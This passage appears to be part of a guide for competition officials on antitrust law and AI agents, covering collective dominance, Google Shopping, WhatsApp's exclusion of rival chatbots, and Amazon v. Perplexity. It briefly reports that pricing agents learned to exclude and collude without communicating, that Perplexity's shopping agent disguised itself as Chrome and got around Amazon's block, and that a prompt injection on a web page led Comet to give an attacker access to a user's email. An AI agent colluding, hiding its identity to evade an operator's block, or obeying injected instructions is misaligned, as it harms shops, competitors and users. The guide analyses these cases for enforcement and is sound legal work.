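In the second version, the agents' provider adds a rule that they may trade only with carriers that hold its certificate. Each carrier has a contract with the provider, so the official still needs evidence of an agreement among the carriers themselves (the "rim"). The official should look for signs that the provider told each carrier, when selling the service, that its competitors had accepted the rule, or that a carrier accepted it only on condition that its competitors did too. With such evidence, the case resembles *Toys "R" Us*. Without it, an American court would probably follow *Cendyn* or weigh the effects of each carrier's contract. In the EU, much would depend on whether the carriers knew that the rule applied to their competitors too. If the provider hid the rule in a software update, it would be easier to blame than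 its customers.

In the third version, the agents exchange no messages about the dispatcher, and each learns from experience to refuse her. This is possible in principle, since the CMA cites research by Nikandrova and Parekh in which language-model agents learned exclusionary strategies on their own. The legal answer may depend on the test that replaces four of the agents with programs that always trade with her. If the fifth agent still refuses, even Sethi would call that independent conduct. If it starts selling to her, the original refusals would still be lawful tacit collusion under the traditional view, but Sethi would call them an agreement if the agents punish insiders who deal with her.

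American courts have not adopted Sethi's theory, so an American official should not rely on it alone. In the UK, the CMA can use a market investigation to remedy coordination without proving an agreement. Elsewhere, the dispatcher's best remaining argument may be that the five carriers, or their provider, abused their market power.

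## Decide whether a powerful firm or group of firms abused its position

The dispatcher can have a case even if nobody can prove that the five agents, which never exchanged a message about her, agreed to anything. Section 2 of the Sherman Act and Article 102 of the EU treaty both restrict what a firm with great market power may do on its own. But both require proof of that power, and each of the five carriers hauls only about a fifth of the loads.

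### Market, power, conduct and effect

An official first has to define the market, because a firm's power depends on what buyers could switch to. The usual test asks whether a single firm that controlled all the trucking on the route could profit from raising its price by 5% or 10%. Suppose carriers quote €1,000 for a haul that costs them €850. A 10% increase raises the profit on each load from €150 to €250, so the increase is profitable unless more than 40% of the loads move to rail or barge. If fewer would move, trucking on this route is a separate market. The test has to start from a competitive price. If the carriers have already raised their quotes together, many shippers may be close to switching to rail, and the market will look wider than it is.

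The next step is to assess market power. The EU's Court of Justice presumes that a firm with a lasting market share of 50% or more is dominant. American courts usually look for a higher share. In *Alcoa* (1945), an appeals court considered 90% enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% doubtful and 33% too little. A high share is weak evidence of power if new carriers could easily lease trucks and start work.

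Having market power is lawful, so the official also has to identify conduct that goes beyond ordinary competition and show its effect. In *Microsoft* (2001), an American appeals court set out an order of proof that other courts have followed. The plaintiff shows harm to competition, the firm may offer a legitimate reason for its conduct, and the plaintiff can then rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighs it. In the EU, the conduct must at least be capable of excluding competitors, but an authority need not wait until they have left the market.

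EU and US law differ most on exploitation. A dominant firm can break EU law by charging unfair prices, although authorities rarely bring such cases. In the United States, a monopolist does not break the law merely by charging a high price. If the five carriers did nothing more than charge the dispatcher €1,300 for a truck, she would have no claim under Section 2.

### Refusals and low prices that American courts allow

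Even a monopolist may usually choose its customers. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a rival owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket for all four. The larger company offered to continue only if the rival took a fixed share of the revenue well below its usual one. The rival refused, and the larger company ended the joint ticket. It then would not sell lift tickets to the rival even at the full retail price. The rival's share of the market fell from 20.5% to 11% in four seasons. The US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up profitable sales with no convincing reason except to hurt its rival.

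The Court limited this exception in *Trinko* (2004), placing *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2. It dismissed a claim that Verizon, a local telephone company, had been slow to connect its rivals' customers. Verizon had shared its network only because a 1996 law forced it to, so the Court could not infer a motive from the end of a voluntary arrangement. A regulator was also already supervising Verizon.

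The refusal to sell return loads looks much like *Aspen*. The five carriers had sold them to the dispatcher for years, and gave up €3,000 a month in fees by stopping. A newcomer who had never bought a return load would have a much weaker case, so the dispatcher should keep her old invoices. Unlike the plaintiff in *Aspen*, though, she faces five separate carriers rather than a single company that owned three of the area's four ski mountains.

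American courts are also reluctant to punish low prices, because customers benefit from them. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court held that anyone who complains of predatory pricing must show that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the predator had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later. Targeted quotes of €70 for hauls that cost €80 would meet the first requirement, but the prices of the simulated firms in Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler would not, because those firms drove rivals out without ever selling at a loss.

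The second requirement is more relevant here, because the accused firm in *Brooke Group*, Brown & Williamson, was not a monopolist. It had about 12% of the cigarette market and could recover its losses only if the other big cigarette makers also kept their prices up, without any agreement to do so. The Court accepted that this was possible but thought it unlikely, because firms find it hard to coordinate without talking. The experiments with pricing agents weaken that assumption considerably, but a plaintiff would still need evidence about the particular agents and market.

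EU law is stricter on predatory pricing. An authority does not have to show that a dominant firm could recover its losses, and prices below average variable cost, which covers only the costs that rise with each extra haul, are presumed to be abusive.

### Google Shopping

Many disputes about outsiders concern self-preferencing rather than a refusal or a price. Self-preferencing is when a platform lets everyone in but gives its own service the best place. The leading case began with websites that compare prices across online shops. These sites depended on Google for visitors, and Google ran its own comparison service.

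In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion. It found that Google was dominant in general search throughout the European Economic Area (EEA) and had given its own comparison service an advantage in 13 countries. Google put that service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the results. It also demoted rival comparison sites using ranking algorithms that it did not apply to its own. Even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results.

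The Commission had to show that a search result's position affected how many clicks it got. It examined 5.2 terabytes of search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries, together with experiments and surveys on how people click. The ten results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on the second page received about 1%. The Commission also found that the top result lost about half its clicks when it moved to third place, so people were not clicking on it only because it was the best result.

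Traffic records also showed that visits to some rivals dropped suddenly after particular demotions, by 85% in the United Kingdom, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France. Over the whole period, visits to Google's own service rose 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany. The timing matters as much as the size of these changes, because a gradual loss of interest in comparison sites would not cause a sudden drop on the day an algorithm changed. An official who suspects a load board of demoting the dispatcher's quotes could likewise use data on clicks by position and on traffic before and after each ranking change.

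On appeal in 2021, the General Court struck out a finding of harm in the market for general search but upheld the finding on comparison shopping and the whole fine. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. Google had argued that its conduct was a refusal to share its results page, which would be abusive only if rivals could not do without the page. The Court disagreed because Google had already let rivals onto the page and then treated them worse there. It also let the Commission assess the promotion and the demotions together, without working out the effect of each alone.

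The Court relied on the particular facts: people look mainly at the top few results, rivals got a large share of their visitors from Google, and those rivals could not effectively replace that traffic. The judgment therefore does not make self-preferencing unlawful in general. A carrier that owned a small load board and listed its own trucks first would probably be safe.

Winning the case did not clearly restore the rivals' business. The Commission ordered equal treatment and left the method to Google, which let other comparison services bid for places in the box. Google's own service had to bid too, although its payments stayed within the same group. Over time, more of the rivals' offers appeared in the box, but clicking on one usually took the shopper straight to the shop. The comparison site had thus become an advertising agent for the shop instead of a place people visited to compare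 prices. Rivals complained about this for years. Some sued for damages, and in November 2025 a court in Berlin ordered Google to pay the German comparison site Idealo about €465 million. Officials checking whether a remedy has worked should therefore measure the outsider's own business as well as how often its name appears.

### Amazon's Buy Box and the Digital Markets Act

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, the page features one of them in the "Buy Box", where a shopper can order with a click. Most sales go through the Buy Box. Amazon is also a seller, and the Commission suspected that Amazon's criteria favoured its own offers and those of sellers who paid for its warehouses and delivery. The Commission was also concerned that Amazon used other sellers' private data to decide what to stock and what to charge.

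The Commission closed the case in December 2022 by accepting binding commitments from Amazon, without finding abuse. Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, and to show a second offer if it differed enough from the first in price or delivery. It also promised to stop using sellers' private data for its own retail business, and to let sellers in its Prime programme choose their own carrier. The promises about the second offer and Prime run for seven years and the others for five. An independent trustee monitors them. If the second offer did not attract enough attention from shoppers, Amazon had to present it differently, which suggests that the Commission had learned from the Google box.

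These cases took years because the Commission had to investigate dominance and effects each time. The EU's Digital Markets Act removes much of that work for "gatekeepers", the largest platforms, which the Commission designates mainly by size. A company normally qualifies if it has a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EEA turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and also runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own services and products above similar ones from other companies, and its ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. To enforce this rule, the Commission does not have to define a market, prove dominance or show that anyone lost traffic.

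The Commission still has to show that the firm treated its own services more favourably and that the rival services were similar, and both points can be hard to prove. It opened a case against Google Search under this rule in March 2024. In March 2025 it told Google its preliminary view that Google still gives its own shopping, hotel, transport, financial and sports results better positions and richer displays than rivals get. Google can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide turnover.

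Many economists object that a flat ban will prohibit conduct that users like. A map inside the search results saves a click, and a company that can combine its products has more reason to invest in them. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that integration in AI may likewise improve quality and reduce transaction costs.

The objection is right in some cases. Suppose a carrier owns the freight load board and can confirm its own trucks instantly, which saves a shipper €15 of staff time. The carrier quotes €960 and the dispatcher quotes €950. Ranking the carrier first then leaves the shipper €5 better off, despite the higher quote. If the carrier quotes €1,000, the same ranking leaves each shipper who follows it €35 worse off. The board's operator can test the effect by swapping the order at random for a few weeks and comparing shippers' total costs, including staff time. The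 result would be relevant under Article 102, where a firm can defend itself by showing that its conduct benefits consumers enough. Article 6(5) allows no such general defence, which makes it faster to apply but means it may prohibit some rankings that help customers.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Authorities have already applied dominance law to AI assistants, in a dispute over the WhatsApp Business API, which companies use to connect their own systems to WhatsApp. Until January 2026, people could use WhatsApp to message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke.

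In March 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built its own assistant into the app. That July, the Italian Competition Authority opened a case over whether Meta was imposing the assistant on its users. On October 15, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface to shut out companies whose main offering was an AI assistant, though an airline, for example, could still use a chatbot to answer passengers. The clause, as quoted by the Authority, let Meta decide which companies were covered at its "sole discretion". The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing assistants from January 15, 2026.

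The Italian Competition Authority moved first, ordering Meta on December 24 to suspend the new terms while the investigation continued (*Meta AI*, 2025). The European Commission had opened its own case that month for the rest of the EEA. In March 2026, under pressure from the Commission, Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee.

On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms within five working days. It was only the second such interim order in more than twenty years under the current rules. The Commission can issue one without proving an abuse, provided that an abuse seems to exist "at first sight" and waiting risks serious and irreparable harm. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) states that Meta appears to have been dominant in consumer messaging in the EEA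 since at least January 2023, and that its fee appears to have the same effect in practice as the ban. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, warned that the market could have tipped before the investigation ended, meaning one company would have gained a lead that others could no longer close.

Meta responded that large companies would now use a paid product for free. It called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta also argued that AI assistants could do without WhatsApp and strained its systems. The Commission rejected both arguments in the full decision, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

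Italy's regulator closed its own case on June 8 because the Commission had extended the EU investigation to cover Italy (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*). In August, Meta appealed the EU's interim order to the General Court (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest.

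The appeal is a serious challenge to the order. The law firm Steptoe notes that in 2001 the EU courts suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health within months, and the Commission later withdrew it. Steptoe also expects the main case to depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or merely attractive. Indispensability would be hard to prove for companies as large as OpenAI, which reach most of their users through their own apps.

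The Commission may not need to prove that access to WhatsApp is indispensable. Steptoe itself notes that withdrawing access a firm once gave is easier to condemn than refusing it from the start. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. It held that when a dominant firm has built a platform for others to use, refusing one of them access can be an abuse even if the platform is not indispensable. Italy's highest administrative court then applied that ruling against Google, as DLA Piper describes. WhatsApp's business interface fits the Court's description well, because Meta built it for other companies.

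The dispatcher's claim would likewise depend on the channel's history. If a dominant provider had opened its channel to every carrier and then cut her off, the WhatsApp case would be a useful precedent. If the five had built the channel only for themselves, she would probably have to show that she could not compete without it.

The Commission used Article 102 even though Meta is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. Steptoe explains that none of the Act's listed duties covered the exclusion of AI assistants from WhatsApp. The Act requires WhatsApp to open up to rival messaging services, for instance, but not to assistants. A list of specific bans works quickly against conduct its drafters foresaw, but it can miss other conduct.

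### What the 84% measures

If a few companies come to supply most agents, many future complaints will be about them. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined this in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, which puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the global market in May 2026.

The figure seems to measure how many people use the three companies' assistants, or how much they use them, rather than revenue or purchases. The trade publication PPC Land traces it to Sensor Tower, which estimates how much people use apps and websites, and Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026) describes it as a share of use. Agents that complete a purchase were not available in France when the opinion came out. The figure also combines the shares of three rivals. They might have 28% each,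 in which case none would be presumed dominant, or one might have 60% and the others 12% each. Because the figure is a worldwide share of consumer assistants, it also doesn't show who supplies agents to freight carriers.

The authority bases its own argument less on the share than on the difficulty of growing in the market after entering it. A new developer can rent someone else's model and launch an agent fairly cheaply. Reaching users is much harder when Google, Microsoft and Meta can build agents into products people already have. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around those companies' assistants, many of which steer users towards the company's other services. The cost of running an agent also rises with use. PPC Land reports that the opinion cites an estimate of $1.20 for a complex task in 2026, compared with four cents for a single answer in 2023.

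In May 2026, the authority also tested how agents choose what to show by putting 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini and logging which websites each one visited and cited. PPC Land reports that, at the product-finding stage, ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4% of questions but cited it in 1.0% of answers. The authority does not consider the results statistically significant. Still, a shop that an agent leaves out would learn little about why from the sources listed under the answer.

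In the accompanying press release, the Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, the authority makes six recommendations:

| Concern | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| New rules take longer to write than agents take to change | Enforce existing law fully, try non-binding guidance first, and make any new rules at EU level |
| Large companies could weaken rivals through investments, default settings or rankings | Competition authorities should watch all three |
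| Developers rely on cloud marketplaces to distribute their models and agents | The European Commission should consider bringing these marketplaces under the Digital Markets Act |
| Users may be unable to compare agents or what they offer | Inform users, study the agents technically, and coordinate the authorities involved |
| Rivals cannot connect, and users lose their history if they switch | Companies should make services work together and let users take their data with them |
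| One company could control the standards that agents use to trade | Develop the standards openly, with no dominant company in control |

The last of these comes closest to the dispatcher's problem. PPC Land describes two competing standards for shopping. Shops can adopt Google's by publishing a file on their websites, but they have to apply to join the one from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. Neither is a bottleneck yet. Four months after Google's standard launched, a scan of more than three million websites found it on 26 of them.

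The opinion does not accuse any company of breaking the law, and its recommendations are not binding. An official could cite it to explain why a market deserves attention, but not as evidence that any firm is dominant.

### Bargaining power that attracts more users

A company might also become dominant because its agents bargain for many people at once. Agranat and Gal (2025) argue in *Fueling Concentration* that this could matter more than the data advantages people usually worry about. When many buyers let one agent shop for them, the agent can get better prices by threatening to take all their business elsewhere. Better prices attract more buyers, which strengthens the threat. Each new user therefore makes the service more valuable to the others, which economists call a network effect. New users also tend to join whichever agent is already largest, so a small lead can grow into a very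 large one.

Suppose a carrier hauls 200 loads a month at a profit of €12 each. One shippers' agent books 50 of these loads and another books four, and each demands €5 off per load. The carrier can find four other loads, so it refuses the small agent. If it can't find another 50, refusing the large agent costs it €600 a month, while giving the discount costs €250. The large agent therefore gets its discount, and the small agent's customers have a reason to switch to the large agent.

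This depends on the carrier being unable to replace the large agent's loads. If it could replace 50 loads as easily as four, the agent's size would bring no advantage. The process also stops if the agent keeps the €5, or if shippers ask several agents about every load. Agranat and Gal offer a theory but no measurements, so it is better to treat concentration by this route as a possibility to check for than as a forecast.

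If they are right, the usual thresholds could be too high to catch the problem. A shop facing an agent that represents 25% of its buyers may have to give in, although 25% is well below the level at which courts find monopoly or dominance. An agent could also combine 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers, and use all three groups as leverage against a shop that sells all three products. An official who examined each market separately would find no share large enough to raise concern.

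The same could happen on the sellers' side. A company that supplied agents to all five carriers could threaten shippers with the loss of every truck except the dispatcher's. But Agranat and Gal cite Harrington's concern that a provider may have grown large because its agents are better. Punishing that growth would also penalize the provider for improving its agents.

### Dominance shared by several firms

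EU law can treat the five carriers as one dominant firm, because Article 102 covers abuse by "one or more undertakings". The clearest example involves the shipping lines that blacklisted disloyal customers on the route between northern Europe and Zaire. Their association, Cewal, had more than 90% of the trade. When an independent line announced a sailing, Cewal scheduled a "fighting ship" for about the same date at a special low rate, and its members shared the lost revenue.

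In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), the Court of Justice held that firms can be collectively dominant when they act on the market as a single entity. The shipping lines in the case had a formal agreement, but the Court added that economic links and the structure of a market can establish collective dominance without one. It upheld the finding of abuse but annulled the fines because the Commission had not properly warned the individual lines. Unlike an American court after *Brooke Group*, it did not require proof that the fighting ships sailed at a loss.

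For markets with no formal association, the General Court set out three conditions in *Airtours* (2002), a merger case, and later applied them to Article 102. Each firm must be able to see whether the others are keeping to the common policy. Each must expect to lose by departing from that policy. Customers and competitors outside the group must be unable to upset it.

The five carriers could easily meet the first condition, since their agents share quotes and truck locations. The second requires evidence of punishment, such as the experiment in which an agent learns that another insider sold return loads to the dispatcher. The third is the hardest to judge. The dispatcher's trucks cost €92 a load to run without return loads, so she cannot undermine a price just below that, but a large shipper with its own trucks might. The official would then also have to show an abuse, because collective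 dominance establishes only that the five have power and therefore a special responsibility.

American law has no settled equivalent. In 1972 the FTC accused the largest breakfast cereal makers of maintaining a "shared monopoly", partly by launching so many brands that newcomers had no room on the shelves. It dropped the case ten years later. Courts generally refuse to add up the market shares of independent firms under Section 2. The section also prohibits conspiring to monopolise, but the dispatcher cannot prove the agreement that a conspiracy requires.

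Hemphill and Wu propose that courts treat parallel exclusion by several firms as a form of monopolisation, with the limits that already protect single firms. The group would be liable only if it had monopoly power and its conduct harmed competition, and it could defend itself by showing sufficient benefits. They think an agreement between the firms should be neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. They say enforcers have avoided such cases partly because of a misreading of Donald Turner, a scholar famous for opposing action against parallel prices. Turner thought the law could treat shared monopoly much like individual monopoly.

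They also want courts to consider the combined effect of many contracts more often, as an existing doctrine allows. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against a company that made advertising films and signed exclusive contracts with cinemas. The company and three competitors had such contracts with about three quarters of the available cinemas. If the five carriers each signed exclusive contracts with companies that lease trailers, a court could consider how many trailers those contracts together left for the dispatcher. The doctrine applies only to contracts, so it would not cover a refusal to sell return loads.

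The main proposal would leave some firms unsure whether they are acting lawfully. A carrier that stops dealing with the dispatcher may act lawfully while the other four still supply her, then become part of a monopoly when they stop too. Hemphill and Wu's limits reduce that risk but don't remove it. The proposal is most persuasive for agents that monitor each other, because each can detect when its own refusal would be the last one needed to shut her out.

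### A network with many owners

The more owners a network has, the less it looks like a single firm. *Airtours* is about markets with a few large companies, because a hundred human managers could hardly track each other. Agents could do so easily, so a large network might meet the first condition where a large cartel would not. But a court would still need a reason to treat a hundred carriers as one entity. A shared channel with rules about whom members may serve would be good evidence, but merely using the same protocol to send quotes would not be.

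If a hundred carriers use copies of one model that is biased against a dispatcher's writing style, they will all refuse her as reliably as a cartel would, even though each copy decides separately. But no carrier would lose anything by accepting her, and none is monitoring the others. The second *Airtours* condition therefore fails, so this probably isn't collective dominance, even though she is as badly off as she would be facing a cartel.

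In both cases an official may do better to look at the company that supplies the model or runs the channel. A provider can be dominant in the supply of freight agents even if it owns no trucks. Because it acts alone, Section 2 could apply as well as Article 102. The official would have to show that carriers cannot readily switch providers. The provider may also lack a motive. Meta had its own assistant to promote, but a provider that hauls no freight gains nothing directly from the dispatcher's lost loads. It might gain if shutting her out helps it keep the other five as customers, or if she uses a competing provider's agent. If neither is true, the provider has most likely written a bad rule, and asking it to change the rule could be quicker than proving abuse.

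## Weigh the reasons given for keeping outsiders out

If the five carriers or their provider shut the dispatcher out, they will probably give a reason, possibly a good one. Many networks lawfully refuse outsiders. For example, a payment network may turn away a shop with a history of fraud, and a hospital need not let visitors' phones join the network that runs its ventilators. Legally, reasons matter only once an official has found an agreement or serious market power. Even then, a good reason may not excuse a boycott that American courts treat as illegal in itself.

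### Five questions to ask about a reason

Suppose the network admits only carriers with €1 million of cargo insurance. An official can ask five questions about this rule.

- Is the aim legitimate? Making sure that someone pays for lost cargo is, but protecting the members' margins isn't.
- Does keeping the outsider out serve that aim? It does if uninsured carriers have left shippers with unpaid losses.
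- Would something milder do? The network might let an uninsured carrier haul loads worth less than €10,000.
- Can the outsider qualify? She can if insurers sell such policies to small carriers at a price they can afford.
- Does the rule apply to insiders too? If two of the five let their policies lapse and stayed in the network, insurance probably isn't the real reason.

American courts have considered similar questions in cases about industry standards bodies. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), an association tested gas burners and gave a seal to those it approved. Gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The maker of a rejected burner claimed that its product was safer and more efficient than approved ones, and that competitors influenced the tests. The US Supreme Court held that these claims, if true, were enough for an antitrust case.

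*Allied Tube* (1988) arose from the steel makers' campaign to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. The jury found that Allied Tube, one of the steel makers, had broken none of the association's rules and at least partly believed that plastic was unsafe. But it found that packing the meeting was not the least restrictive way to oppose plastic, and held the company liable. The Supreme Court upheld the result. An official therefore doesn't have to prove that the carriers are lying about their reason, because a sincere worry doesn't excuse acting on it unreasonably.

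In the EU, a dominant firm can defend itself by proving an "objective justification". It must show either that its conduct was necessary, for instance for safety, or that it brings consumers benefits that outweigh the harm and could not be achieved by milder conduct. Courts rarely accept this defence. The nail gun maker Hilti tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, claiming those nails were dangerous. In 1991 an EU court answered that public authorities enforce product safety, and that Hilti had never asked them to act. An official can likewise ask whether the carriers reported the danger to anyone before the dispatcher complained.

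### Evidence for the usual reasons

Networks often cite security and fraud as reasons to exclude outsiders. The best evidence is a record of losses that compares outsiders with insiders. Suppose thieves posing as carriers stole 40 of 2,000 loads that shippers gave to outsiders, but only 5 of 2,000 that they gave to insiders. If each load is worth €20,000, the 35 extra thefts cost €700,000, or €350 per outsider load. Losses that large justify some precaution, but if a €5 phone call to check each truck's registration would prevent 30 of the 35 thefts, a ban would prevent only five more, worth €50 a load. Adding the €5 call, shippers would be better off with the call than with a ban whenever outsiders save them more than €55 a load.

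Identity checks between agents guard against impostors, which were a real problem in the Hugging Face incident, where one agent posted under another's name. The network should be able to produce records of impersonation, or at least a sound analysis of how it could happen. A certificate should also prove only who the sender is. The check is serving some other purpose if the dispatcher can show her haulage licence and still can't get a certificate without buying the provider's agent.

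A quality standard is easier to defend if the network wrote it down before the dispute, applies it to insiders too, and has records of the harm that poor quality causes. The network also has a better reason to intervene when that harm falls on people who didn't choose the risk. A late truck that blocks a loading bay delays everyone behind it, while a shipper who knowingly picks a slower carrier delays only itself.

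Insiders may also say that they paid to build the network and that outsiders would use it for free. Their accounts can show what they spent, and a fair fee will often solve the problem. If the five carriers spent €120,000 on the channel, a sixth could pay €20,000. If the five refused that offer, it would suggest that they want something other than their money back. A fee that outsiders can't afford would exclude them as a ban would.

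### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the best-known current dispute, the outsider is an AI agent that a shop is trying to keep out. The AI start-up Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating it.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. He wrote that when Amazon blocked the assistant that August, Perplexity took less than 24 hours to release a version that got around the block. He demanded that Comet's agents identify themselves and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store. He gave three of the usual reasons: customers' data was at risk, the agent might miss the best price or delivery option, and Amazon had spent billions of dollars on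 its shopping experience.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California computer hacking laws. It argued in its complaint that trespass is no less unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025). Perplexity had already accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

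In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon, but an appeals court paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). On August 4 the appeals court cancelled the order, mainly because the user, not Perplexity, enters the store. Judge Smith, who wrote the opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), warned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for using such a tool.

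The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's expert described several security risks, but only one involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The claim that the agent made shopping worse was too abstract, and it was unclear whether customers would blame Amazon for an agent they had chosen themselves.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. That ruling sent the case back to the trial court. It concerns only access under the hacking laws, and Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its customer terms of service. Nobody has yet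 decided whether blocking the agent breaks antitrust law.

Amazon's best argument is that a shop can't manage the risks of software it can't recognise. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla engineer, describes a demonstration in which Comet summarised a Reddit page and gave an attacker access to the user's email as a result. Asking an agent to identify itself is also much milder than banning it.

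Perplexity's best argument is that identifying the agent would make it easy to ban. Browsers have long imitated each other's labels because websites treat browsers with unfamiliar labels worse, and even Chrome's label contains the names of rivals' software. Educated Guesswork adds that an agent can ignore the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display. Amazon therefore has a financial reason to keep agents out, apart from any security concerns.

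On this evidence, Amazon's security concern justifies a label, and perhaps a rule that the user must confirm each purchase, but not blocking an agent that identifies itself and passes a reasonable security test. Amazon's chief executive also says that outside agents often show wrong prices and delivery estimates (Fortune, 2025). Even if he is right, this quality concern is weaker, because customers who dislike the results can stop using the agent.

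Amazon also has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' sites. Some of those retailers told The Information they thought Amazon's bots had led to out-of-date product information. Retailers can opt out, which fits Amazon's view that each shop should decide whether to allow agents. But running Buy for Me makes it hard for Amazon to argue that shopping agents are too unreliable to use on someone else's site.

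The dispute has since spread. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's new Muse agent, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, reports that Walmart welcomes agents, which suggests that a large shop can tolerate the risks. But Amazon isn't alone in its caution, since users have also had trouble with agents on the sites of Delta, Yelp and eBay.

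An official should ask Amazon what an outside agent would have to do to qualify. Amazon's reason is credible if it publishes a security standard and admits any agent that meets it, but looks like a pretext if no competitor's agent can ever qualify. An antitrust claim would still have to establish Amazon's market power, which is at issue in a separate case brought by the FTC and 17 states. That case is due for trial early in 2027, according to WNYC's *The U.S. sues Amazon again*.

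### Safety cooperation between AI companies

Competing AI companies also want to cooperate on safety. They might warn each other of attacks, test each other's models or agree to release new models more slowly. The outsiders here are smaller developers and customers.

In September 2026 an antitrust lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the companies from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern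 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

One view is that existing law already allows genuine safety work. Courts can weigh its benefits against its harms, and companies can work through a standard-setting body. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller says companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. Companies can also ask the Justice Department about a plan in advance. The department resumed giving such advice in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026).

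The opposing view is that legal doubt discourages useful cooperation. The US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors and were still asking for comments on new ones in early 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models but remain unsure what they may lawfully share, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect safety work as it already protects the sharing of information about cyberattacks. A bill by Senators Banks and Schiff would create a narrow exemption for sharing threat information (Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

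The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Both views are partly right, because they fit different kinds of cooperation. Existing law can probably accommodate companies that share attack reports or test methods and don't discuss prices or release dates. Guidance would reassure them. An agreement to slow down is much riskier because it directly limits competition. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), which one of the Chamber's experts cites, engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and left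 that judgment to Congress. Guidance can't remove this risk because it doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. Companies that want legal certainty for a joint slowdown therefore probably need an exemption.

A slowdown that binds only the companies that agree to it might help smaller developers catch up, but it would harm them if it came with tests or licences that only the largest companies could afford. The safety reason is most convincing if the companies can name a specific danger, independent scientists set the tests, and smaller developers get the same warnings at a price they can afford.

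### A dispatcher too slow for the protocol

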